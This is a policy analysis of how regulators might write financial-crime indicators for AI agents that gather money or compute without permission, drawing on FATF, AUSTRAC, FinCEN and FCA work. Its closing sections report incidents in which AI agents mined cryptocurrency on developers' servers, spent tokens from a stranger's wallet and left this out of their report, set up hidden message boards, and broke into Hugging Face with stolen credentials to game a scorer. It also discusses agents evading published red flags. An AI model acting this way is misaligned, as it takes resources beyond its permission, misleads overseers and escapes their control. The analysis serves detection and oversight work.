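FATF calls general AI "still-theoretical" and says it could pose unpredictable risks. Even here, it imagines criminals using the system and does not discuss a system that accumulates money for itself.

The four longer scenarios follow the same pattern.

| Scenario | What the AI does | Who directs it |
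|---|---|---|
| False paper trail | Writes invoices and other documents so that stolen money looks like trade income | Fraudsters who need to hide the source of their money |
| Agents for a professional launderer | Make purchases, deposits and very small payments through a series of accounts, at moments of low risk | The launderer who designed the agents |
| Network of straw account holders | Recruits and manages the account holders, and moves money through hundreds of their accounts | The organisers, who also use deepfakes to pass identity checks |
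| Sanctions adviser | Searches laws and company structures, then ranks routes around the controls | A specialist at a small firm that sets up companies and trusts |

All four are misuse, because a criminal wants the result.

If no criminal were involved, the second scenario would change least, because its agents already make the payments and decide when to make them, and a bank would see much the same activity whoever had started it. But a launderer begins with dirty money and wants to disguise it, while an agent accumulating resources would first have to get money, and might then keep it or spend it on computing power. An indicator written for the launderer's agents would flag money that keeps moving, so it could miss an agent that saves. The third scenario would be harder to adapt, since an agent with no human partner would have to recruit hundreds of people by itself.

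FATF says that several of its scenarios draw on real-world cases but does not say which. The third may be one of them, because it has the details one would expect from a case file, such as hundreds of accounts and millions of dollars laundered each month through online gambling and gaming, but this is only a guess from its style. A bank that reads all four scenarios cannot tell which methods investigators have seen and which a working group invented, although it would have good reason to treat them differently. An authority that writes indicators from scenarios could easily avoid this problem by labelling each scenario as hypothetical or based on a real case.

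The indicators in the scan are narrower than the scenarios. For deepfakes, FATF repeats signs that some FIUs have developed. Most of these also appear in FinCEN's alert, but the use of the same device by different counterparties is not among its nine red flags. FATF has written scenarios about agents but lists no signs for them. Instead, it recommends detection methods, including network analysis, shared intelligence and tests of monitoring systems on synthetic data about how agents behave. It does not explain why it lists no signs for agents, though it does warn that criminals can train AI on published typologies.

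AUSTRAC, Australia's FIU and money laundering regulator, went further into forecasting when it updated its national assessments of financial crime on 12 May 2026. *Money laundering update 2026* says that AI will broaden existing risks rather than form a separate channel for laundering. AUSTRAC expects AI to make it more efficient to commit identity fraud, produce false documents, use shell companies and imitate normal customer behaviour. Several contributors thought AI might also reduce criminals' need for professional facilitators. That would remove one human from the chain, but a human criminal would still own the money.

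AUSTRAC's *Proliferation financing update 2026* (2026) says AI is "likely to become an accelerant" for people who finance weapons programmes. They could use it to create and manage networks of front companies, invent entities, forge shipping papers and plan ways around sanctions. AUSTRAC expects a similar effect on terrorist financing and says the small sums involved are already hard to tell from ordinary consumer spending, according to *The wash cycle is going digital* (2026), a summary of AUSTRAC's updates by the law firm HSF Kramer.

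These are an official body's forecasts about things that have only partly happened. Finance Magnates, in *AUSTRAC Names AI and Virtual Assets as New Laundering Layer*, pointed out that AUSTRAC gave no figure for the share of laundering that involves AI and no enforcement statistics on it. So an FIU can publish warnings about the future without waiting for numbers. But AUSTRAC is extending a trend that it says agencies already observe, and its chief executive said in the announcement that criminals were already using AI to fabricate identities and forge documents. The two updates on laundering and weapons financing contain no indicators for AI, so a bank that took them seriously would still have to work out what to look for.

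### How one set of scenarios turned out

Deepfakes offer a rare chance to compare scenarios with what later happened. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, Bateman (2020) described ten scenarios for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation. The paper was published in July 2020, more than four years before FinCEN's alert. FATF's horizon scan cites it, so at least one scenario exercise of this kind has reached official work.

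Bateman had a handful of documented cases to work from. In one from 2019, criminals apparently cloned a German chief executive's voice and persuaded his British subordinate to send $243,000. More than thirty experts also discussed an early draft, and they disagreed sharply about how serious the threat was. For each scenario, Bateman described an established crime, imagined how AI-generated media could improve it, and judged whether criminals would find the new method worth the trouble.

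| Bateman, July 2020 | Later official account | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice or face tricks a company into making a payment | FinCEN: criminals have reportedly impersonated executives this way | Foreseen, with one case already known |
| A cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble | FinCEN: scammers may do this in family emergency schemes | Foreseen, but with no figures on how common it is |
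| Deepfake audio or video helps someone open accounts under false identities | FinCEN: criminals have opened accounts with suspected AI-made identities and laundered fraud proceeds through them | Foreseen in one sentence, without an assessment |
| No scenario on AI-made images for identity documents | FinCEN: the main method in the alert | Missed |
| Technically skilled criminals are the likeliest users | FATF: anyone with a smartphone can make a convincing deepfake in minutes | Out of date within five years |
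| Fake private remarks and AI-run social media accounts are among three priorities | Neither is among FinCEN's red flags | Untested, since the alert covers fraud on institutions and their customers |

Bateman's most instructive miss concerns identity documents. He knew that AI could produce photographs of people who did not exist, and he described how fake social media profiles used them to defeat searches for reused pictures. He also listed forged paper documents, but among the older, low-tech tricks, and he did not consider putting a generated face on a forged document. His one sentence about false accounts cites a blog post by iProov, which sells face verification and so had a commercial interest in the warning, but the warning was correct.

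The mistake about users came from a judgement about the skill and resources that deepfakes required. In 2020 cloning a voice took planning and some technical skill, so Bateman expected many criminals to keep to simpler methods. He thought deepfakes would be neither feasible nor profitable for indiscriminate "grandparent scams", in which callers pose as grandchildren who need money. FinCEN wrote in 2024 that generative AI had greatly reduced the resources needed to make convincing fakes, and Europol told FATF's roundtable that low-skilled offenders could now use such tools without training. Neither gives numbers for grandparent scams, so his specific prediction may still be right. But a scenario writer who assumes that the skill and resources needed today will stay the same can go wrong quickly, and those needed to run AI agents may change just as fast.

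If a regulator had turned Bateman's three priorities into red flags in 2020, banks might have trained staff to doubt a familiar voice on the telephone, which would have helped. Watching for faked remarks by executives or networks of false social media accounts would have helped little, because neither would usually appear in a customer's records. Banks would have had no warning about passport photos. However, Bateman did suggest that institutions reconsider checks that rely on a voice or a face, which still looks like good advice.

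The comparison does not test the most important step, turning scenarios into indicators, because Bateman did not write any indicators for banks. At most three of FinCEN's nine red flags have a clear precursor in his paper: the photo that matches a gallery of AI-generated faces, and the two that rely on software to detect AI images or text. The others came from what banks found in their files, such as contradictory documents and customers who blamed technical glitches during a live check, and excuses like that are hard to predict without seeing real cases.

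His method would also be harder to apply to misaligned accumulation. Each of his scenarios adds a new tool to a crime that people already commit, so he could assume a criminal who wants money and compares costs. An analyst writing about a misaligned agent also has to guess what the agent wants. The deepfake result is only one example, and other papers from those years may have done better or worse.

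Bateman recommended that regulators start with modest steps and keep monitoring, rather than act at full strength. He thought reliable data would probably come too late, but that it was hard to justify spending scarce resources on a largely theoretical problem when banks had measurable losses elsewhere.

### Weapons financing, where cases were scarce

Authorities have also written indicators for proliferation financing, a crime that produces few prosecutions. It is the funding of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes, including payments for parts that also have civilian uses. A payment for a pump meant for a weapons programme looks like any other payment for a pump. In 2008 FATF published a report with 20 "indicators of possible proliferation financing".

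Nine years later, Brewer (2017) reviewed the field for King's College London in *Study of Typologies of Financing of WMD Proliferation*. Brewer called FATF's report the most comprehensive study to date, but found that most governments and financial institutions were still unclear about what proliferation financing looked like and therefore rarely used financial detection against weapons programmes.

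Brewer's study replaced part of the guesswork with 60 cases concerning North Korea, Iran, Syria, Pakistan and India. According to APG, the material came from governments and financial institutions, court records, United Nations panel reports, and the press. Brewer used it to modify and categorise the 2008 indicators. Stewart, Viski and Brewer (2020), in *Combating the financing of proliferation*, say that FATF later incorporated their typologies into an updated report.

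This precedent gives some support to people who want to act now. FATF published its list without waiting for a long series of convictions, which gave later researchers something to correct. Even the revised version used court records as only one of several sources.

The precedent is weaker on the main point, because weapons programmes already existed in 2008. Governments knew which countries were buying and had reason to look for the payments. FATF had few prosecutions to draw on, but it could describe real conduct. An authority writing about misaligned accumulation today might have neither prosecutions nor conduct to describe. Brewer's finding also shows that a list can go unused for years. It does not show whether the 2008 indicators were too vague, banks saw too few cases to learn from, or nobody pressed them to look, and each explanation would call for a different remedy.

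Indicators based on past cases can also miss new methods. In a paper for the think tank CNAS (2018), Brewer expected the financial signs of any weapons programme over the next five to ten years to follow the "classic patterns". Eight years later, AUSTRAC still finds front companies, opaque ownership and disguised trade, but it also finds that cryptocurrency has become a major source of money. It reports that people linked to North Korea stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. An analyst who relied on the older cases would have known how such programmes hide payments for goods, but could have underestimated how much they would steal.

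### What tests of capability add

A scenario is easier to take seriously if an AI system can carry out its steps. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, which tests the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running without help, including obtaining money and computing power. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of nine. The models could rent servers from cloud companies, but struggled to pass the identity checks that financial firms use and to set up copies that would last. AISI's researchers concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

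Models improved quickly on such tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best recent models succeeded on about 60 per cent of its replication tests, up from about 5 per cent in 2023. AISI still doubted that a model could complete the whole sequence unnoticed in the real world. Both publications describe models that are now old by the field's standards, so they are better evidence of a trend than of what agents can do at the end of 2026.

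Cryptocurrency could let an agent get money without a bank account. Much of it sits in smart contracts, programs that hold and pay out funds automatically, and a flaw in one can let an outsider take the money. In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published EVMbench, which measures how well agents find, repair and exploit such flaws. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 72 per cent on the exploitation tasks, while GPT-5, about six months older, scored about 32 per cent. The agents worked on a private copy of a blockchain, so nobody lost money.

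Results like these help an analyst choose between scenarios. If identity checks are the hard part, an agent is more likely to use its owner's existing accounts, or cryptocurrency wallets that require no identification, than to open a bank account under an invented name. The first institution to see the money might then be an exchange where the agent converts its cryptocurrency, and an authority that wrote its indicators for new bank accounts would have warned the wrong firms. Using test results gives scenarios a practical advantage over those based on reasoning alone, although the hard part could change with each new generation of models.

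The tests show that agents can obtain money, but give little evidence about whether they are inclined to. Researchers told the agents to obtain it, so the agents had authority for what they did, and the results support a scenario in which a criminal gives the order at least as much as one in which a misaligned AI accumulates money. A bank also cannot learn from a score what to look for. For that, testers would have to record the financial details of each run, including what the agent entered on an application, how long it waited between payments, and what it did when a check failed. A payment company could take part by providing test accounts and keeping the same records it keeps for customers. Draft indicators from those records would still come from a staged event, but analysts would no longer have to invent the agent's behaviour.

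## The case for provisional and restricted guidance

Instead of waiting or publishing a full list of red flags, an authority can take smaller steps. It could describe suspicious conduct without mentioning AI, collect labelled reports before it writes any red flags, test draft indicators on simulated payments, send draft indicators only to a few institutions, or give the indicators an end date. It could adopt any of these without the others, and each has its own weaknesses.

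All of them build on something authorities or researchers already do, and some closely resemble proposals about AI. In October 2026 Jessica Rusu, a senior official at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), signalled that near-miss reporting for AI agents was becoming a priority, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

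| Proposal | Existing practice | Status for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators that describe conduct, whoever performs it | Many published red flags | Extension |
| A key term for SARs before any red flag | FinCEN issues key terms with its alerts | Extension; the FCA's near-miss reporting is similar |
| Tests on simulated transactions | Research datasets and an FCA trial | FATF recommends them against criminals' agents |
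| Circulation to selected institutions | Non-public advisories and information-sharing schemes | FATF recommends shared intelligence against criminals' agents |
| A review or expiry date | Temporary reporting orders | Extension |

"Extension" means only that the practice exists for other crimes. Someone may already have suggested it for AI agents.

### Conduct that looks the same whoever is behind it

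A bank does not always need to know who or what is behind a payment. In July 2026, FinCEN issued an alert on fraud against federal student aid (FinCEN 2026). Fraud rings enrol "ghost students" at colleges under stolen identities and collect the aid left over after tuition. A student has to stay enrolled for 60 per cent of the term to receive the full refund, so someone has to do the coursework. Fraudsters may use chatbots for this, and the FBI also knows of rings that pay accomplices. Either way, the bank sees a college refund arrive in an account, so a red flag about that account would cover both cases.

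An indicator for misaligned accumulation could work the same way, with wording such as "An account in a business customer's name receives part of the firm's income, and the owner does not recognise the account." An AI agent, a dishonest bookkeeper or an identity thief could have opened the account, and the bank can freeze the money and investigate without first determining who did. Because the indicator covers several kinds of offender, more of its alerts should be justified than if it covered only misaligned agents, and it would be useful even if no such agent ever appeared.

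However, banks may already have rules that catch much of this. The indicator also produces little evidence about AI, because a bank that reports a stolen identity and closes the account may never learn that an agent opened it. Nor does it help when the only problem is that the agent lacked permission, such as when it pays for servers that look like any other business expense.

### Labelled reports before red flags

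A key term, like the one for deepfake reports, could fill part of that gap. In its student aid alert, FinCEN asks institutions to put "FIN-2026-FSAFRAUD" in the SAR field for notes to FinCEN and again in the narrative. It also asks them to select the category for other kinds of fraud and write "Federal Student Aid Fraud" beside it.

FinCEN had plenty of evidence by then. The alert describes a North Carolina woman who applied for aid in the names of some 80 complicit students between about 2016 and 2023. A judge later sentenced her to five years in prison. The term appeared about ten years after her scheme began. An earlier label might have brought related reports together sooner, although that is easy to say in hindsight.

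For misaligned agents, FinCEN could reverse the order and issue the term first. In a short notice, it would ask institutions to use the term when they suspect that software is operating an account and can find no person who admits to authorising it. Suppose a payment company notices odd transfers and telephones the named owner, who has never heard of the account. The company would file a SAR as it does now, with the term added, and describe how the account was opened, which login or device controlled it and where the money went. FinCEN could then ask the AI developer, if anyone can identify it, whether its logs match the reported activity.

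A few matched reports would show the sign and the conduct together, which might satisfy some people who favour waiting. The burden should be small, because banks would use the term only for accounts they already find suspicious and would not have to search for anything new.

The number of reports would be a poor measure of how common the conduct is. Banks would label only what they noticed, and a cautious compliance officer might add the term to any account that makes payments at night. Many of the labelled accounts would probably belong to human fraudsters using bots. If no reports came in, FinCEN would not know whether no such agents existed or banks had failed to recognise them. FinCEN would also have to avoid citing the raw total as evidence of a threat.

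The FCA's near-miss reports could supply the information a bank lacks if they came from firms that use agents, because those firms know what they authorised. Rusu also said the FCA would work with industry, other regulators and leading AI companies on a framework for "agentic finance", in which AI systems manage payments and deal with one another. The framework would cover an agent's identity and the authority delegated to it. A bank with access to a reliable record of that authority could check directly what the agent was allowed to do.

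### Tests on simulated money

An authority can also test a draft indicator on simulated transactions before any reports arrive. *AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,090,173 transactions over 195 days. The artificial customers had spending habits based on Australian household statistics, and some laundered money in ways taken from AUSTRAC's guidance. In one pattern, a customer splits a large sum into payments of less than $9,500 to stay under the reporting threshold. In another, the money passes through up to eight layers of accounts. Laundering accounted for 1,745 of the transactions, or 0.16 per cent. On test data from the simulation, a detection program caught 97 per cent of the laundering, and 84 per cent of the transactions it flagged were laundering.

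Those results partly reflect how the researchers built the simulation. One pattern they planted in the data was customers splitting payments to stay below a threshold, and the program's inputs included signs of this splitting. They did not give the program the rules that generated the data, but a detector that looks for a known pattern should do well on data built to contain it.

Laundering was also much more common in AMLNet than in some real banks, where it accounts for one transaction in 21,000, according to the paper. If the program's false alarm rate were the same at those banks, only about one in seven of its alerts would be correct.

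A simulation of misaligned agents would rest on less well-supported assumptions. AUSTRAC's guidance describes how people launder money, but an analyst would have to invent much of a misaligned agent's behaviour. AMLNet's ordinary customers are also a poor comparison group, because their behaviour is modelled on household spending. The test would need to include lawful firms that use software to do their buying, because without them the indicator would seem better than it is.

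The FCA has tried to make the ordinary side more realistic. In *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering Project Report*, Gosland, Mueller and colleagues (2026) started with real banking data that the supplier had anonymised, added laundering patterns designed by experts, and generated an artificial dataset from the combination. Their method creates each transaction independently, so it reproduces sequences of behaviour poorly, and a bank would probably need to see a sequence to recognise an agent. In some cases they could not tell whether a pattern came from the added laundering, the privacy protection or an interaction between the two. They warn that firms might mistake such an artefact for a real sign of crime.

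The FCA's dataset can contain only known typologies, and Gosland and colleagues worry that firms will tune their systems to "yesterday's risks". There is no known typology of accumulation by misaligned AI to plant in such a dataset, although researchers could use records from staged tests instead.

Simulations are therefore better at rejecting a draft indicator than at approving one. If an indicator flags thousands of realistic lawful businesses, that is useful evidence against it, but an indicator that catches every simulated agent may only match the simulation.

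### Sharing a draft with selected institutions

A draft indicator that survives such tests could go to a few institutions first. In the United States, the best-known channels for this kind of sharing come from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Section 314(a) lets law enforcement agencies ask institutions, through FinCEN, to search their records for people or organisations suspected of terrorist financing or money laundering. Because these requests require names, they are poorly suited to sharing a draft indicator. They might help after an incident, if investigators knew which company's name an agent had used and wanted to find other accounts under that name.

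Section 314(b) lets institutions share information with each other about possible money laundering or terrorist activity, and protects them from liability if they follow the rules. A bank and a cryptocurrency exchange could use it to combine their records of one agent's payments. But an agent that gathers money without permission may not be engaged in either activity. Lawyers could argue that money the agent diverted is the proceeds of theft or fraud, but those offences normally require a person with intent. Banks might want FinCEN to confirm that the protection applies before they share anything.

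The UK's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT) is a closer model. It brings investigators and selected financial institutions together to share information about cases and methods. A similar group could run a draft indicator on its members' accounts for six months without closing any of them, investigate a sample of the alerts and report how many had an innocent explanation. The trial would measure false alarms among real customers, which a simulation can only estimate, but it could not measure how many misaligned agents the indicator missed.

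FinCEN's non-public advisories would reach more institutions than a trial group, but they are better suited to giving warnings than to collecting results.

### When an AI system can read the list

One argument for restricting indicators is that AI can read them. FATF warns that criminals can train AI to recognise and avoid red flags by having it analyse typology reports, guidance and other regulatory documents. A misaligned agent might find the same documents without a criminal's help. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, and many agents can search the web. A list published in 2027 could be in the training data for a model released in 2028. A developer could try to filter out the list, but news stories and compliance blogs would repeat its contents.

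Publishing the list of red flags would help only an agent that is trying to avoid notice. If an agent rents extra servers because it has misjudged how much freedom its user gave it, it has no reason to hide the payment, so it would probably behave the same way even if it had read the list.

When an agent conceals what it is doing, the effect of publishing red flags depends on how much it would have to give up to avoid them. Some signs are incidental and easy to change, such as the hour at which a payment leaves the account. Publishing those mostly helps the agent avoid them. Other signs are hard to separate from the agent's goal. An agent that wants computing power has to get it from someone, and one that wants an account has to satisfy whoever checks the application. To avoid these signs, it might have to settle for less, move more slowly or involve a person who could report it. Publishing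 them could therefore hinder the agent even if it read the full list.

Deterrence is harder to predict. A launderer who reads a list of red flags may worry about prison, which has no obvious equivalent for an AI system. A system that estimates its chances of success might still drop a plan that banks seem ready to catch, or it might look for another plan. It is unclear which is more likely, and the answer could differ between models.

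Secrecy is unlikely to protect an indicator permanently either, though it may give an authority some time. A list sent to thousands of institutions also reaches their software suppliers, consultants and trainers, and some of them use AI systems to read documents. An agent might also learn from experience which payments a bank questions. FATF says detection techniques in this field can quickly become obsolete.

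If agents learned to avoid every known sign, their accounts might look unusually clean. An FCA horizon scan, as summarised on Mondaq, suggests that the main sign of crime may become "suspicious perfection" rather than anomaly. A bank probably could not use this sign on its own, because a careful small business with a good accountant also has clean accounts.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Huda and colleagues published their data and described the patterns they had planted, so readers can check how closely the detector's inputs match those patterns. Nobody without access to a restricted list could check it in this way. A trade association could not point out that the fourth indicator describes most online shops, and a customer who lost an account would have even less information than now.

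A restricted list would also be hidden from the people best placed to recognise an unauthorised agent. A shop owner may be the only person who knows that nobody approved a second account, and a published indicator could prompt the owner to look for one. Developers could use a public list to test their agents before release.

An authority could publish part of an indicator and restrict the rest. It could describe the conduct in general terms but withhold the amounts, timings and combinations that trigger an alert, much as banks keep the exact settings of their monitoring software confidential. Signs that are easy to avoid would stay restricted, while those that are hard to avoid could be public.

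### Giving an indicator an end date

An end date is meant to stop a guess from turning into permanent policy. The authority would announce in advance when the indicator will lapse and what evidence would justify renewing, changing or withdrawing it. The default matters most, because a busy agency may never get round to withdrawing an indicator that stays in force indefinitely. If the indicator lapses unless renewed, the agency has to decide whether to keep it.

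An indicator's expiry date has to leave enough time to learn from its use. If banks need a year to turn a red flag into a working rule, an indicator issued for twelve months would expire just as the first results came in. Two years might be more realistic, though AI agents may have changed a good deal by then. A key term needs less preparation, so FinCEN could review it sooner.

The results of the review could be hard to interpret. Suppose a published indicator produces forty useful reports in its first year and two in its second. Agents may have stopped doing what it describes, or they may have learned to do it in ways the indicator misses. A restricted indicator would leave less doubt, because agents would have had less chance to read it.

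People who favour waiting object that provisional measures tend to become permanent, and FinCEN's history partly supports them. Under American law, its geographic targeting orders, which require extra reports from businesses in particular areas, expire after 180 days unless FinCEN renews them. FinCEN announced the first such orders for cash purchases of expensive homes in Manhattan and Miami in January 2016, then renewed and widened them for years. The renewals may have been justified, since the orders were binding and covered a known method of laundering, but the time limit did little to make the orders temporary.

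A red flag could stay in use after its expiry date. A bank that has paid for a monitoring rule has little reason to delete it, since an examiner may ask why the bank stopped looking. To prevent this, the authority would have to tell banks and examiners, when it issues the red flag, that a bank may switch off the rule on the expiry date without giving a reason. FinCEN's proposal to stop examiners from second-guessing reasonable decisions would help, if it becomes final and banks trust it.

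### The FCA's consultation and the firms outside the room

The FCA is already considering how to issue guidance faster. On 23 October 2026 it published CP26/38, a consultation on changes to its Financial Crime Guide. The Guide contains self-assessment questions and examples of good and poor practice, and imposes no new rules. Legal 500's *Financial Crime Update* (2026) notes that the FCA still expects firms to consider the Guide when they design their controls. British firms may therefore feel some of the same pressure that red flags put on American banks.

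Under the consultation's proposals, firms that use AI or other outside tools to fight financial crime would have to supervise them properly and test them in proportion to the risk. The material on data security would also cover AI, deepfakes and synthetic identities, which combine real and invented personal details. Neither Legal 500 nor Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes a proposal about an AI system that acts without anyone's permission.

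In CP26/38 the FCA also says it is considering further ways to provide timely guidance on financial crime, and explains some of them. The usual process is slow. For the previous update, the FCA consulted in April 2024 and published the final text on 29 November, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. The law firm CMS reported that respondents had asked for examples of AI being used to detect financial crime, and that the FCA replied that it was exploring whether future updates might be needed. The next proposals came almost two years later. Comments on them close on 24 December 2026, so firms are unlikely to have a final text before 2027. A provisional indicator with an end date would suit the FCA's aim of faster guidance, but the FCA is not known to have proposed one.

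The Guide has a clear advantage over a restricted list because anyone can read it. CP26/38 is relevant to every firm the FCA supervises for financial crime, and Investment International's *FCA consulting on adding AI and crypto risks to Financial Crime Guide* describes unregulated lenders and cryptoasset businesses as its target audience. On the day it published the consultation, the FCA announced restrictions on six lenders over concerns about their money laundering controls. These six belong to a class of firms that must register with the FCA for anti-money-laundering supervision but do not need its full authorisation.

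Supporters of immediate action object that restricted guidance would miss the firms where an agent may have more success, such as a small lender, a new payment firm or an exchange with weak identity checks. A taskforce tends to invite institutions with experienced investigators and good data. If the authority also invites hundreds of small firms, it loses much of the secrecy the group was set up to protect.

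A key term avoids some of this conflict, because FinCEN can send it to every SAR filer without revealing which signs any of them looks for. But cloud companies do not file SARs, and they may be the first to deal with an agent that seeks computing power more than money.

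## Whether the incidents of 2025 and 2026 count as cases

The incident closest to misaligned accumulation so far set off a cloud company's firewall, and no bank is known to have seen any part of it. Three others from 2026 bear on whether a first case already exists: an AI model spent test tokens from a stranger's wallet, hundreds of agents broke into the platform Hugging Face, and American banks reportedly found unapproved agents in their customers' accounts.

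### Mining on the developers' own machines

ROME is an AI programming agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and the training favours whatever succeeded. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on the model, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers early one morning. Some were attempts to reach the internal network. Other traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn newly issued coins.

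The developers first treated the violations as an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting or an outside break-in. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the model had started the steps that led to the traffic. The agent had diverted some of the team's processors to mining, and in one instance it had opened a remote-access channel to an outside computer. No prompt had asked for these actions, and the tasks didn't require them.

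This is good evidence that the agent ran the code, but weaker evidence about why. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training, meaning that it was a means to another goal, but they also say that mining was no use for the tasks, so it is unclear what that goal would have been. The team also built many of its training tasks from public code repositories, so the agent might have run mining software that was already in one of them. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the developers describe the model as starting the steps itself, which is some evidence against it.

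A wallet address would help settle the matter, because mining software normally has to be given an address for its earnings. If the address belonged to a known criminal group, an outside break-in or a planted program would look much more likely. The developers do not mention an address, an amount or a beneficiary. They do say that the mining raised their costs, so the agent used up something of value even if nobody received any cryptocurrency.

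### Test tokens from a stranger's wallet

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was assigned to update a cryptocurrency trading app and publish code on Sepolia, a network for testing Ethereum blockchain software. Publishing there requires a small fee in test tokens, which websites called faucets give away, but the model could not get any. OpenAI "supplied no funded wallet and gave no permission to spend funds" from accounts the model found, according to the company's incident report, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*.

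The model looked for wallets whose recovery phrases were already public, checked 362 addresses and found one with enough tokens to pay the fee. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the reasoning it wrote during the task, which considers whether using the funds is ethical, then describes them as "effectively abandoned" and Sepolia tokens as valueless. The model spent the tokens and completed the task, but its final report left out where they had come from.

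Engadget says the agent hid the act. OpenAI says more cautiously that the response "did not disclose" it. A model can leave a detail out of a summary without trying to deceive anyone, but the question of permission had come up in this model's reasoning, so simple oversight is less likely. The omission mattered because OpenAI discovered the incident only on 25 September, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*. That was 91 days later, even though the company held the model's complete reasoning.

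Grigera Naón (2026) points out in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that the tokens had little real-world value. This limits what the incident can show about money. In the model's written reasoning, the lack of value was one reason for going ahead, so the model might have stopped if the wallet had held real currency, or it might have found another justification. OpenAI drew the narrower conclusion that a model can substitute its own estimate of harm for the owner's permission. The company has since added safeguards against live internet access in cases like this one.

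### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Earlier, in May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of these experiments, the agents had not been given internet access or a way to communicate, but they found ways to get both through the company's research systems. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of such incidents, one agent left a note on 12 May asking others for a missing file. The exchanges grew into a message board on an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage on 4 July, which erased the board, but agents had set it up again by 8 July.

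METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated using data from OpenAI. It found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Seven hundred of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had to cross OpenAI's corporate network and use stolen credentials to reach Hugging Face.

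The three investigations described in *Deviant Machines* reached different conclusions about the motive, and none found a financial one. Hugging Face thought the agent had tried to cheat after inferring that the platform held the test's solutions. METR found that agents most often joined because they were curious about how the test was scored and hoped to trick the scorer. OpenAI reported that most of the agents already had the right answer but stated in their reasoning the mistaken belief that the scorer also checked whether they had used the intended method.

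Training may have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that some received rewards after doing so. The pattern resembles the test-wallet incident, in which the faucets failed and the model found another source of tokens. If agents commonly go wrong this way, a misaligned agent may take money to get past an obstacle in its task, and may take only as much as that requires. However, two incidents at one company are weak evidence that the pattern is common.

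Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July but could not yet say which model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. A bank that found a strange agent in an account would probably also depend on the AI company to identify the model.

### Agents in customers' bank accounts

The October 2026 reports are the only ones of the four that involve banks. They come from an Axios investigation that relies on unnamed sources at several banks. Axios reported that large American banks had detected third-party AI agents operating inside customers' accounts without the banks' approval. Some appeared to be acting without the customer's instructions.

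Most of what the banks saw was less alarming than that. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Madison Mills, who covers AI for Axios, said that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password, which breaks the bank's terms. Her example of an unapproved action was an agent that called a bank to complain without asking the account holder. She said the agents were not hacking or draining accounts. Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps* also describes transactions that banks blocked after customers had shared their login details.

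A customer's agent may therefore lack the bank's permission to enter its systems, or the customer's permission for what it does there. Only acting without the customer's permission could be misaligned accumulation, because the bank is not the agent's developer, operator or user. An agent that uses a shared password to pay its owner's electricity bill breaks the bank's rules but does what its user wanted. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made a similar distinction in response to the report, saying that users had authorised most of the activity it described.

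People also use the word "rogue" differently. Sacks reserved it for agents that act without a user's authority and whose actions might amount to cyberattacks. In Scripps News' *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks*, the security analyst Jake Williams applies it to any agent that carries out its task in a way its developer or deployer did not anticipate. The agent with the complaint is rogue by Williams's definition but probably not by Sacks's. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits the Hugging Face agents if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals of their own. The meaning of Morgan Stanley's statement that it had observed no "rogue AI agents" on its platforms depends on which definition its staff had in mind.

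Nobody has published a count of the agents that acted without instructions. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, warned that thousands of rogue agents could be operating across financial platforms, according to Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*. Richard Wurster, who runs the brokerage Charles Schwab, gets a daily report on how often the firm has blocked an agent, and said "it's not many". That report covers only agents that Schwab recognised and stopped, and most of them probably belonged to customers who had given them access.

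### The four incidents side by side

| | ROME | Test wallet | Hugging Face | US bank accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system take real value? | Yes, computing power; no coins reported | Hardly any | Access and data, no money | None reported |
| Was it unauthorised? | Yes, on the developers' account | Yes | Yes | By the bank, yes; by the customer, only in some cases |
| Was the intent human? | No human request known | A person set the task, not the taking | People set the test, not the break-in | Usually, because customers had invited the agents in |
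| Did a regulated financial institution see it? | None known | None known | None known | Yes |
| Is a report to an FIU known? | No | No | No | No |
| Did the system keep or build on what it took? | Not reported | No, it spent the tokens on fees | Agents rebuilt their message board and used stolen credentials to go further | Not reported |

The row on FIU reports says the least, because SARs are confidential.

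ROME is the strongest candidate for a first case of misaligned accumulation. If the developers are right, an agent diverted computing power to mining without permission or instruction. The agent arguably gathered nothing, since it only misused processors that already belonged to the project. But mining turns computing power into money, and nobody can say where that money would have gone only because the wallet address is missing.

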